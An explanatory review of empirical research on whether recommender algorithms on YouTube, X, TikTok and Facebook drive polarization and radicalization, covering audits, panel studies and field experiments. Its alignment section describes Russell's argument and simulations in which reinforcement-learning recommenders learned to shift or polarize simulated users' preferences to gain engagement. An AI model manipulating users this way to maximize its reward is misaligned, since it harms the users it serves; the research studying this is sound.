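# Do recommender algorithms cause polarization and radicalization? The empirical evidence

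## What exactly is claimed, and what would show that it is true?

A recommender algorithm is software that selects and orders the posts or videos a platform shows each user. Recommenders fill YouTube's home page, the main feeds of Facebook and Instagram, and the "For You" feeds of TikTok and X. Since the early 2010s, critics have claimed that they narrow what people see, make political opponents more hostile to each other, and lead some viewers into extremism. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make machines pursue people's actual goals, cite recommenders as an early case of a machine doing harm by pursuing the wrong goal. These claims are separate, and evidence for one may not support the others.

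### How an engagement-ranked feed works

Most large platforms use engagement ranking, which orders items by the predicted chance that the user will click, watch, reply, like or share. The usual comparison is a chronological feed, which lists posts from followed accounts with the newest first. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that platforms rank by engagement because a click gives quick feedback on whether to show a particular post to a particular user at a given moment. A company may care about revenue or about keeping users happy for years, but neither goal provides such quick feedback.

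The process starts with a rough filter that cuts the available items to a few hundred candidates. A model then estimates how likely the user is to take various actions on each candidate, mostly from how similar users treated similar posts. A formula combines the estimates into a score, and the software sorts the items and makes adjustments, for example to stop one author from filling the feed. The user's response joins the data behind the next round of predictions. The description of the "For You" feed that X (2026) published in May lists fifteen predicted actions and combines them in a weighted sum:

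score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights. The sizes of the other weights can decide which post ranks higher. According to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, documentation for Twitter's 2023 code weighted a like at half a retweet and a reply that the author answers at 75 retweets. Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a retweet and a 0.1% chance of an answered reply. Its score is 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.075 = 0.145. If post B's chances are 4%, 1% and 0.4%, its score is 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.30 = 0.33. Post B ranks higher, although users are far more likely to like post A. Platforms also change these weights, so any finding about a ranking algorithm needs a date. On 13 August 2026 X added its working weights to its public code. Antipov (2026) reported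 in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that copying a post's link then counted as much as 40 likes.

Because responses feed back into the ranking, the people who react most have the most influence over it. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, built a simplified news site to study this. Readers clicked an article on a ranked list and could then highlight it. A click added 1 to the article's popularity, and a highlight added a further η, a reward that the platform sets. With η at 100, one reader who highlights counts for as much as 101 who only click, and readers with extreme views highlight more. Full personalization gave left, centre and right separate lists, but each side's list still combined its moderates with its extremists. The extremists' favourites rose, and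 moderates read more of them because people tend to click what is near the top. In an experiment with human participants, a strong highlight reward combined with strong personalization produced more extreme and more divided reading than a ranking with neither. The experiment measured only clicks, so it did not test whether anyone's opinions changed.

The same loop makes it hard to separate the effect of recommendations from the viewer's own tastes. Yesterday's viewing shapes today's recommendations, which shape today's viewing and perhaps the viewer's tastes as well. If someone's viewing grows steadily more partisan, the recommendations may have caused the change or merely responded to it. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives the example of two students who click the same three articles on student politics, Alice because she cares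 about politics and Bob because he has spotted his friends in the cover photos. The recommender's records of the two are identical. The Knight First Amendment Institute considers "the algorithm or the users" a false choice, since both together produce the outcome. Researchers can still find out what the same people would have watched, believed or done under a different ranking.

### The popular claim

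In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the best-known early version of this worry, Eli Pariser argued that personalization would surround each person with congenial information and hide the rest. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci went further in a 2018 *New York Times* column that called YouTube "the Great Radicalizer". After she watched videos of Donald Trump's rallies, YouTube began to offer her white supremacist material. She argued that YouTube's system, built to hold attention, had come to recommend content more extreme than whatever people started with because it kept them watching. In 2019 Kevin Roose, a reporter at the same newspaper, wrote about Caleb Cain, a young American whose viewing history of more than 12,000 videos showed him moving into far-right YouTube and later out of it, partly through left-wing channels.

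In Pariser's filter bubble, recommendations should match the user's current leanings, whereas in the "rabbit hole" that Tufekci and Roose described, they should become gradually more extreme. A platform could easily produce either pattern without the other. Cain's history shows that a path to more extreme recommendations exists, but not how common it is or what Cain would have found without the recommendations.

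### Polarization and radicalization

Affective polarization is attachment to one's own party and dislike of the other. Surveys usually measure it as the gap between a person's ratings of the two parties on a feeling thermometer, which runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). A voter who rates her own party 80 and the other party 30 has a gap of 50. If her rating of the other party falls to 24, the gap grows to 56. If both ratings fall by ten points, the gap stays at 50, even though she likes both parties less. Studies often report effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much an outcome typically varies across people. If gaps have an SD of 30 points, a feed that widens the average gap by 3 points has an effect of 0.1 SD.

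Polarization of opinion grows when people's positions on issues such as gun control or the minimum wage move apart. It is separate from hostility toward the other party, since voters can loathe that party while agreeing with much of its programme, or disagree sharply without loathing anyone. D'Ignazi and colleagues report a third kind, audience polarization, which is the distance between what left-leaning and right-leaning readers click.

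Radicalization means movement towards extremist views or action, and few studies measure it directly. Chandio and Nithyanand (2025), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, came closer than most by asking Americans whether they would support groups that break the law or use violence for their cause. Most researchers measure a stand-in, such as whether people watch or comment on extremist channels, as Ribeiro and colleagues did in an influential 2020 study of YouTube. But people also watch such channels out of curiosity or to argue.

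Averages can also hide large effects on a few people. Suppose a feed widened the thermometer gap by 50 points for one user in a thousand and had no effect on anyone else. The average gap would rise by 0.05 points, far too little for a survey to detect, but on a platform with a billion users, a million people would have changed drastically. Conversely, a feed that made everyone two points colder towards the other party might not turn anyone into an extremist.

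### Four links, and which studies can test them

The popular claim depends on a chain:

exposure (what the algorithm shows) → consumption (what people watch or read) → attitudes (what they come to feel and believe) → behaviour (how they vote, protest or, at the extreme, use violence)

A study of one step in the causal chain provides little evidence about the next. For example, users engage with less than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute.

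Audits test exposure, meaning what a platform recommends to its users. Researchers create automated accounts, give them a viewing history and record the recommendations, or they collect the recommendations that real users receive. An audit can show that recommendations lead from mainstream to extremist videos, and how quickly they do so for an account that follows a fixed rule. But automated accounts don't have preferences or lose interest as people do, so they can't show how many people would follow those recommendations.

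Panel studies follow what the same real people view over months or years, so they can test claims about consumption. They can show how many people watch extremist content and whether those viewers came through a recommendation, a subscription or a link from elsewhere. Adding surveys lets researchers link viewing to attitudes, but only as a correlation. Chandio and Nithyanand surveyed 1,100 US adults in August 2021 and again a year later, and classed 158 of them as having become more extreme. Only 52 of the 158 had enough recorded YouTube viewing to analyse. The videos those 52 watched contained 13% more language of grievance and 6.8% more angry language than the videos watched by 286 people whose views had held steady. Angry videos may have changed them, or people who were already growing angry may have sought out the videos. The classification is also noisy. It used each person's larger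 change across two issues, which pushes scores upward even when answers vary only at random.

Field experiments can test causation because they change the feeds of randomly chosen users and compare those users with others whose feeds stay the same. On average, the two groups have the same prior tastes. With surveys and browsing data, a single experiment can trace effects from exposure to attitudes and sometimes to behaviour. Meta and outside academics ran the largest of these experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Most field experiments last weeks or months, whereas the popular claim is about effects over years. They also change only a few users' feeds. If engagement ranking does harm because politicians and video-makers learn that anger gets them more engagement, both groups are affected, and comparing them will miss that harm.

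Another weakness of the standard laboratory experiment is that it assigns people a video to watch. Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) point out in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* that this estimates the effect of making everyone watch the video, including the many who would never have chosen it. For their own experiments, they built a YouTube-like site, randomized the slant of its recommendations and let participants choose what to watch.

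### The two alignment claims

The first alignment claim is that engagement is a poor proxy for what users value. If so, a feed that maximizes clicks and viewing time will differ from the one users would choose on reflection. Misleading thumbnails spread on YouTube, for example, while it optimized for clicks. In 2012 it switched to expected watch time, which is also only a proxy. A second essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that companies have a commercial motive to tune feeds to engagement and return visits, because these measure the attention they can sell to advertisers. In *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), Quanta Magazine summarized the computer scientist Stuart Russell's general argument that nobody can write down and correctly weight everything people care about, so a machine that maximizes a fixed objective will neglect whatever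 its designers left out. The claim about feeds could be true even if no user became more polarized. To test it, researchers can ask users what they think of the posts that ranking adds.

The second, stronger claim is that a system rewarded for engagement may learn to change its users so that they become easier to predict. It comes from Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell writes that the way to maximize clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", and that people with more extreme politics tend to be more predictable. He presents this as already happening and counts the resurgence of fascism among its consequences.

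A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum quotes the passage in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing…* and accepts its logic for a sophisticated enough system, but doubts that it describes present ones. The contributor argues that changing what people want is hard, and that any gain from making them more predictable would probably be negligible compared with the simpler gain from showing them what they already like to click. The discussion there also produced a good test, which is to ask whether training would still favour extreme content if it did not make users more predictable. If it would, because such content gets clicks at once, then any radicalization is a side effect of optimizing for clicks, and Russell's mechanism is not needed to explain it.

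The difference depends on how many future clicks count toward the system's reward. Suppose item A has a 10% chance of a click and leaves the user unchanged, while item B has a 6% chance but shifts the user's tastes so that every later recommendation has a 15% chance. Over ten recommendations, always showing A yields 1.0 expected clicks, while starting with B yields 0.06 + 9 × 0.15 = 1.41. A myopic recommender, which maximizes the chance of the next click, picks A. A system trained by reinforcement learning to maximize total clicks picks B, provided it has had the chance to learn the effect. X's published scoring formula looks myopic, since each term predicts a reaction to the current post. But companies also judge whole versions of a feed by return visits, and this could favor versions that influence users even if no single prediction rewards that influence.

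### What the simulations show

The main simulation of the second claim comes from *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell. Each simulated user had a preference, represented as a direction on a circle, and chose items according to it. Preferences then drifted towards whatever the user expected to find more rewarding given what the system was offering. Users chose less randomly in one region of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there.

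The long-horizon recommender moved users far from their starting preferences and bunched them together. Its engagement score was 7.49, against 5.71 for the short-sighted recommender. But when Carroll and colleagues scored the items users had chosen against the preferences those users started with, the long-horizon recommender scored −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99. Judged by their starting preferences, the more engaged users were getting nothing of value. Penalizing the long-horizon recommender for moving users away from their initial preferences, and from those they would have developed under random recommendations, raised its score on initial preferences to 6.21 and cut its engagement score to 5.28. The short-sighted recommender also shifted preferences, though less, so a shift among real users would not by itself show that a recommender gains engagement by changing their preferences.

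Kasirzadeh and Evans got a similar result with political content. Their system, trained with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, consistently learned to polarize simulated users early on so that later recommendations would succeed more reliably.

Both simulations show that the incentive is coherent and that ordinary training methods can find it. Neither shows that it has operated on a real platform, because the researchers wrote the rules by which users change. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setup in which the system would act on its incentive, and that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation of this kind occurs in practice. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model of Opinion Dynamics* (Araújo, 2026) shows how much results can depend on such a rule. When simulated people only moved towards opinions they met, a platform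 that ignored opinion reduced fragmentation, and one that matched like with like preserved echo chambers. When Araújo also let very distant opinions repel people, an effect for which the psychological evidence is mixed, the neutral platform drove opinions to the extremes and the like-with-like platform slowed that movement.

Evidence from real users would have to show that a recommender changed what people want, that the change made them more predictable or more engaged, and that training favoured the recommender for that reason. Even the first is hard to establish. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) distinguishes a change in a given user's interests from a change in who uses the platform. If moderates leave and partisans stay, the average user becomes more extreme and easier to please without anyone changing their mind.

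## Does YouTube's recommender lead people to extremist videos?

Since 2019, YouTube's recommender seems rarely to have introduced people to extremist channels, although it still recommends extremist videos to people who already watch them. Its earlier behavior, in the period Tufekci and Roose wrote about, is much less certain. Researchers have argued about this largely by criticizing each other's methods, and most new study designs try to fix a weakness in an older one.

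### Commenters who moved towards the far right

The best-known evidence for a "radicalization pipeline" comes from YouTube comments. For *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) collected 330,925 videos from 349 channels and more than 72 million comments. They sorted the political channels into three groups by how extreme they were. The "Intellectual Dark Web" is a loose set of academics and podcasters, such as Jordan Peterson and Joe Rogan, who discuss contentious subjects like race and IQ. "Alt-lite" creators flirt with white supremacist ideas but deny being white supremacists, while "Alt-right" creators openly promote ideas such as a white ethnostate. The sample also included 68 large media channels for comparison.

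The researchers then followed people who in 2017 had commented only on channels in the two milder groups. Of those they could still track in 2018, about 12%, or more than 60,000 people, went on to comment on an Alt-right video, compared with about 5% of people who had commented only on media channels. Roughly 40% of those commenting on Alt-right channels in 2018 had earlier commented only on the milder groups. Few of the commenters seem to have been there to argue. When the researchers read 900 random comments from the three communities, only five criticized the video.

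Many people therefore probably moved from milder channels to more extreme ones, but the comments don't show why. Alt-right channels had published only a little over a fifth of their videos before 2016, so someone who already wanted such material in 2013 would have found little to comment on.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the recommendations separately and found much weaker evidence for a pipeline. Between May and July 2019, without logging in, they recorded more than 2 million recommendations of two kinds: channels suggested on another channel's page, and videos suggested beside the one playing. They then simulated a user who clicks on five recommendations in a row. Starting from an Alt-lite channel, this user reached an Alt-right channel about 4% of the time through channel recommendations. Through video recommendations, the figure was about 0.05%, even though the simulation left out the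 large majority of recommendations, which led to videos outside the sample. Video recommendations like these can hardly explain the migration of commenters, unless they were very different in earlier years or for users with a viewing history.

### Audits with and without a viewing history

Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019), in *Algorithmic Extremism*, argued that YouTube steers people away from extremism. They classified 816 political channels and estimated how many recommendations flowed between the categories. Most flowed towards mainstream outlets. Conspiracy channels sent 5.5 million more recommendations to the "Partisan Right" category, which Fox News dominated, than they received from it. White nationalist and conspiracy channels received almost no recommendations from any category.

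However, Ledwich and Zaitsev collected these recommendations with an anonymous account that had no viewing history. In *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"*, McCann objects that the results therefore apply only to new users, since YouTube's engineers describe a system that uses each user's viewing history. Ledwich and Zaitsev doubted that personalization would change the recommendations drastically, though they had noticed them becoming more specific with each video watched. McCann's objection applies equally to the recommendation data of Ribeiro and colleagues.

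In some places, YouTube may not steer even new users towards mainstream content. Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026), in *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, ran about 12,000 sessions with blank accounts in YouTube's French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign. Each session started from a random news video and let autoplay choose the next four. Between the first step and the fifth, recommendations of established news outlets fell by 29% and those of creators native to YouTube rose by 27%. Among politicians' channels, those of the far left and far right received more than a hundred times as many recommendations as those of moderates.

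That ratio partly reflects how Figeac and colleagues counted. They labelled politicians by party, so a campaign speech by Jean-Luc Mélenchon, a leading presidential candidate, counted as far left whatever he said in it. An interview with a moderate on a television channel counted as television. They had no measure of how many videos each side had uploaded or how popular those videos were, so they could not tell whether the algorithm favoured the extremes or moderates had neglected YouTube.

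To find out what happens once YouTube knows a user's tastes, researchers had to give their accounts a history. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* reports an experiment of this kind on YouTube, Reddit and Gab, in which only YouTube promoted extreme content. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, did it on a far larger scale. They trained 100,000 automated accounts, each of which watched 100 videos from one of five political positions, from very left to very right. To place a video, they looked at who shared it on Twitter and counted the left-wing and right-wing public figures those people followed:

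slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

The scale runs from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right). After training, each account recorded its home page and then followed the "up next" recommendation 20 times.

The accounts mostly saw more of what they had watched. The top video on the home page was also very right 65.5% of the time for very-right accounts, and very left 58% of the time for very-left accounts. But following the recommendations barely made the videos more extreme. The average slant of the very-right videos that very-right accounts watched rose from 0.77 to 0.79, and the equivalent average on the very left moved from −0.75 to −0.79.

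Haroon and colleagues were more worried about a list of "problematic" channels, none of which the accounts had watched in training. These channels made up only 1.2% of recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth, but 36% of accounts encountered at least one along the way. The list included QAnon and white nationalist channels, but also socialists, the Intellectual Dark Web and religious conservatives, a category in which Ledwich and Zaitsev had put Ben Shapiro, so the 36% is not the share of accounts that YouTube led to extremism.

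### What people actually watched

Automated accounts click on whatever comes next, so researchers have also studied real viewers. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, a 2021 panel study by Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues, followed the web browsing of a large representative sample of Americans from 2016 to 2019. On average, people's viewing didn't become more radical over the months or during long sessions, as it should have if recommendations steadily pulled them towards the extreme. People who watched radical videos also tended to visit similar sites outside YouTube, and 36% to 41% of views of such videos came from external links, which suggests that these viewers were looking for the material. However, the browsing records showed only what people opened, not which recommendations they ignored.

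*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) used a browser extension to record the videos that 1,181 Americans watched from July to December 2020 and the recommendations YouTube showed them. About 6% watched at least one video from an extremist channel, and 15% watched at least one from an "alternative" channel, a milder category close to what others call "anti-woke". 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels.

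Most of these viewers had chosen the channels in some way. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of all views of extremist videos. About half of the views of alternative and extremist videos followed a visit to another website, but so did 41% of the views of ordinary videos. Viewing was also strongly related to prior attitudes. Many participants had answered questions about hostile sexism in 2018, on a scale from 1 to 5. The study's model predicted that someone at the bottom of the scale would watch alternative channels for 0.4 minutes a week and someone at the top for 383 minutes, with a wide margin of error. Racial resentment also predicted such viewing, but not once the model included hostile sexism.

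Chen and colleagues also defined a "rabbit hole" precisely enough to count how often one occurred. They applied four conditions in turn:

| Condition, added to those above it | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The video came from a more extreme type of channel than the last one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
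| The person did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Only 1% of participants took such a path to an extremist channel. But when someone was watching an extremist video, 54% of the recommendations beside it were for other extremist or alternative videos. This contradicts Ledwich and Zaitsev's view that the recommender steers committed viewers away from such videos.

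If people mostly seek these channels out, something other than recommendations must explain why the channels grew. In 2019, the political scientists Munger and Phillips had proposed an explanation based on supply and demand, in which an audience for radical politics already existed and YouTube gave creators a cheap way to reach it. They rejected the idea that watching a video spreads radical ideas like a "zombie bite". Their account doesn't clear YouTube of responsibility, because the company also lets these creators earn money, which encourages them to make more videos.

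Chandio and Nithyanand, whose survey linked angry videos to increasingly extreme views, have since tested whether changes in the videos published come before or after changes in what people watch. For people who became more extreme, a rise in anger in newly published videos helped to predict a rise in the anger of what they watched about three days later. The reverse was also true, which would fit a loop where creators and audiences make each other angrier, but both could also be reacting to the same news. Two other results don't fit well with the rabbit-hole theory. The people who became more extreme favoured mostly news channels, including CNN, MSNBC and Fox. And the anger in the videos they watched fell by about 30% between the first and last quarters of the year, while it rose by 11% for people whose views had stayed the same.

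### Copying a user, then letting the algorithm choose

Neither audits nor panels show how a person's viewing would have differed if they had relied on the recommender alone. An audit might find that the recommender serves partisan videos to a partisan account, but a real user with that account might have chosen even more partisan ones. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) designed an experiment to make this comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*.

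They took 125 viewing histories from a panel of Americans, 93 of them heavy in far-right videos and 32 centrist. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos in the same order, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed only recommendations for 60 videos. One always took the top video in the sidebar, another picked at random from the sidebar, and the last picked at random from the home page. The researchers scored each video by the partisanship of its channel and subtracted:

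user's preference = partisanship of the user's videos − partisanship of the recommended videos

Suppose the real person's next 60 videos average 0.15 on the right-wing side of the scale, and the automated account that takes the top sidebar video averages 0.10. The difference is 0.05, so relying on the recommender would have made this person's viewing less partisan. If the automated account had averaged 0.20, the difference would be −0.05, and relying on the recommender would have moved their viewing further right.

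The differences were positive, with a baseline gap of 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for random sidebar videos and 0.047 for the home page, on a scale where video scores had an SD of 0.08. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the number of far-right videos in a person's history. The recommendations did not become more partisan over the 60 videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that the recommender, if anything, moderates what people watch. This is compatible with the results of Haroon and colleagues, since YouTube can offer right-wing videos to a right-wing viewer and still offer fewer than that viewer would choose.

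In a second experiment, the researchers measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations change when a user's viewing does. Accounts with a far-right history switched to watching what a centrist watches. Within about 30 videos, far-right recommendations had nearly vanished from the sidebar, whether the account had watched 30 far-right videos before the switch or 120. The home page changed more slowly. It still showed a few far-right videos after 90 centrist ones, and these persisted more when the account had a longer far-right history. A person who loses interest in far-right videos can therefore get rid of most of the recommendations fairly quickly, but only by watching other videos.

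An important limit of the design is that the real person's 60 videos don't show what they would have watched without a recommender, because YouTube was making recommendations to them at the time and probably had been for years. The subtraction therefore compares recommendations alone with recommendations and choice combined. Suppose the sidebar offers 29 moderate videos and one extreme one, and the person always clicks the extreme one. An account that picks at random will look moderate, and the whole difference will count as the person's preferences, even if they would never have found the extreme videos without the sidebar. The accounts also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and the histories came only from desktop computers.

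### Do slanted recommendations change minds?

The findings so far concern what people see and watch. In a study published in 2025, Liu and colleagues examined attitudes, using the YouTube-like site described earlier in four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. Participants started with a video about a policy issue such as gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more from the recommendations. Some were shown recommendations mostly from the same side as the video they had just watched, and others were shown an equal mix of both sides.

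The slanted recommendations changed which videos people chose, but had little effect on their policy views or their hostility to the other party. Because the researchers made the recommendations more slanted than YouTube's own, this result does not depend entirely on how slanted YouTube's were at the time. It also casts doubt on the assumption that people adopt the views in the videos they are led to watch. But participants watched for only one session, and the videos were about ordinary policy debates. Liu and colleagues say that their results do not rule out effects from years of viewing or on especially susceptible people, and that academic experiments can't reliably detect very small effects.

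### Before 2019, and the people whom averages hide

In 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend less "borderline" content, videos that come close to breaking its rules. It later claimed that watch time from recommendations of borderline content and harmful misinformation had fallen by half. Chen and colleagues note that nobody had independently checked such claims against data on what users did. If the claim is true, critics may have been describing a real problem that YouTube then reduced.

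Nobody can now audit the older system. The comments Ribeiro and colleagues collected go back far enough but don't include recommendations. The best evidence on the earlier period is the panel from 2016 to 2019, which counts against a large average effect. Later studies may also mistake the recommender's old effects for people's own preferences. Someone whom YouTube led to an extremist channel in 2017 might subscribe to it and hold resentful views by 2020, and so appear to have sought it out. Even the 2018 survey answers were collected too late to rule this out.

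These studies could also have missed serious harm to a few people. In the 2020 panel of 1,181 participants, recommendations led 1%, or about a dozen people, to an extremist channel, and most of them may have closed the video and forgotten it. If one in a thousand such viewers went on to adopt extremist views, the panel would most likely include none of them, but there would be about 2,500 among YouTube's more than 250 million active users in the United States.

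## What do ranked feeds amplify, and is it what users want?

YouTube viewers usually choose their next video, but people on X, Facebook and TikTok mostly scroll through posts in an order set by the platform. Researchers measure the effect of that order as amplification, the extra reach a post gets in a ranked feed compared with a chronological one. On Twitter, now X, ranking has amplified right-wing parties more than left-wing ones in most countries studied, and it has favoured angry and hostile posts. In the one study in which researchers asked users what they wanted, users wanted the algorithm's political picks less than the political posts in their chronological feeds.

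### Twitter's own experiment

When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a chronological timeline to measure how well the ranking worked. By 2020 this group included nearly 2 million daily active accounts. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021), a study carried out at the company, compared this group with a random 4% of users who had the ranked timeline.

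For each day, they counted the users who saw at least one tweet from a party's legislators. A tweet counted as seen if at least half of it stayed on screen for half a second. The ranked group was four times as large, so apart from a small correction the formula is:

amplification = (ranked users reached / (4 × chronological users reached) − 1) × 100%

Suppose a party's tweets reach 10,000 users in the chronological group and 60,000 in the ranked group on the same day. The ranked group is four times as large, so equal reach would be 40,000 users. Since 60,000 / 40,000 = 1.5, the amplification is 50%, which means a user with the ranked timeline was 50% more likely to see the party's tweets that day.

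The study covered 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries from April to August 2020. Ranking extended the reach of every major party, but in six of the countries the main right-wing party gained more than the main left-wing one. The gaps were widest in Canada, where the Liberals gained 43% and the Conservatives 167%, and in the United Kingdom, where Labour gained 112% and the Conservatives 176%. The gaps were smaller in the United States, Japan, France and Spain, and Germany had no significant difference. Being in government doesn't explain the pattern, since the Conservatives governed in the United Kingdom but not in Canada.

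Twitter's ranking did not favour extreme parties. The AfD and Die Linke in Germany, Vox in Spain, and the National Rally and La France insoumise in France generally gained less from it than moderate parties in the same country. The French YouTube audit by Figeac and colleagues suggested the opposite, but it could not adjust for how much each side had published, whereas the Twitter study compared two groups of users whose feeds drew on the same tweets. The Twitter study covered only elected politicians, so ranking could still have amplified extremist activists.

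When Huszár and colleagues calculated amplification for each politician separately, they found no link with party. This can differ from the party-level result because a party's reach counts each user only once. Suppose two politicians each reach 100 users on the chronological timeline and 200 on the ranked one, a gain of 100%. If they always reach different people, their party's reach also grows by 100%, from 200 to 400. But if they reach the same 100 people on the chronological timeline and different people on the ranked one, the party's reach grows by 300%, from 100 to 400. The right's advantage may therefore have arisen partly because ranking spread its politicians' tweets across more separate audiences.

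For US news, the results depended on who judged the outlets' politics. With ratings from AllSides, a company that rates media bias, the ranked feed amplified links to partisan outlets more than links to centrist ones, and links to the partisan right slightly more than links to the partisan left. With ratings from a rival, Ad Fontes Media, the feed amplified links to the partisan left relatively little, by 10.5%, and also amplified links to neutral outlets less than most.

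These figures probably understate the effect of ranking, because users with the chronological timeline also saw tweets that users with the ranked timeline had retweeted.

### Do right-wing accounts gain because they are right-wing?

Twitter's system predicted likes, retweets and replies, so a party whose tweets provoked more of them would gain reach even if the code contained nothing about politics. Even a large gap between parties therefore does not show that anyone programmed Twitter to favour the right. Extra reach also does not show that users became more polarized, because the formula counts people who had a tweet on their screens, whether they liked it, disliked it or barely noticed it.

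Huszár and colleagues suggested that the parties' different strategies on Twitter might explain the gap, but they didn't test this. Data from *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) later made a test possible. In February 2023, four months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, that study recorded the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 US users at the same moment. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) matched 188 of the right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones and counted how many participants each account reached in each feed.

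Ranking again increased exposure for right-leaning accounts and reduced it for left-leaning ones, whether the user was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. Musk's account reached 94 of the 376 participants in the chronological feed and 179 in the ranked one. Most of the other accounts that gained heavily belonged to provocateurs and influencers, while those that lost exposure included the Associated Press, the *New York Times* and the satirical site The Onion.

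Efstratiou and colleagues then used a language model to label "agitating" tweets, those that stir up conflict, from 2,667 accounts. These made up an average of 30% of tweets from right-leaning accounts, 22% from left-leaning ones and 12% from neutral ones. Accounts gained reach if they posted more of these tweets or if Musk had replied to or retweeted them. Accounts that posted more about politics lost reach, so ranking seems to have favoured conflict rather than politics itself.

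After adjusting for these and other differences, such as verification and follower numbers, Efstratiou and colleagues found that right-leaning accounts gained no more than neutral ones, but left-leaning accounts still lost. Behaviour may therefore explain the right's gains, but not all of the gap between the two sides. Musk had also interacted with 99 of the right-leaning accounts, about twice as many as expected if he had ignored politics. His replies were not randomly assigned, so he may have been drawn to accounts that were already rising.

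### TikTok and Facebook

TikTok's main feed consists almost entirely of recommendations, so comparing it with posts from followed accounts would reveal less. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026), by Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, instead compared automated accounts trained on different parties' videos. Each account spent a day watching up to 400 Democratic or Republican videos, then six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. The accounts appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Of the 567 runs, 323 could be compared, and the rest ended too early or had no suitable match.

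Over 27 weeks, the Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content from their own side than the Democratic accounts did from theirs. The Democratic accounts saw about 7.5% more content from the other side, most of it attacks on Democrats.

Yasir Zaki, one of the researchers, goes too far when he argues in PsyPost's *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds* that differences in how people engage with the videos can't explain the skew. Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for public counts such as likes, views, comments and shares, but the public can't see how long people watch each video, and TikTok has reportedly used predicted watch time in its ranking. If Democrats tend to keep watching videos that annoy them, an engagement-ranked feed could produce the same skew.

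Facebook's feed is also politically divided, though it's less clear how much of the division comes from ranking. *Asymmetric Ideological Segregation In Exposure To Political News on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023) used aggregated data on 208 million US users during the 2020 election to compare the political news people could have seen in their feeds, the news they saw and the news they engaged with. Segregation, the degree to which liberals and conservatives get different news, was already high in the news people could have seen and rose at each step. Conservatives also had a substantial set of sources that almost no liberals used, and most of the stories Meta's fact-checkers had rated false circulated there.

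Ranking may not explain why the news people see is more ideologically segregated than the news available to them. In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, the blogger solomonmg points to an experiment from the same 2020 project in which ranking showed people less political content from like-minded sources than a chronological feed did. Both findings can be true, because the newest posts in a feed are not a random sample of everything available. Comparing outlets can also make liberals' and conservatives' reading look more alike than it is, because they may share different articles from the same newspaper.

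Twitter's ranking did not create a filter bubble either. According to Efstratiou and colleagues, people on the left and right had more accounts in common in their ranked feeds than in their chronological ones, perhaps partly because so many on both sides saw Musk's posts. Ranking showed Democrats in particular more posts from the other side.

### Hostile posts that readers did not want

Users might still have been getting the posts they wanted. Milli and colleagues asked their 806 participants about the first ten tweets from each feed, mixed in random order. For each tweet, people reported the emotions it expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was hostile to political opponents and whether the tweet made them feel better or worse about each side. The table gives the differences between the two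 feeds in standard deviations of the chronological feed's ratings.

| What readers reported | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
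| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

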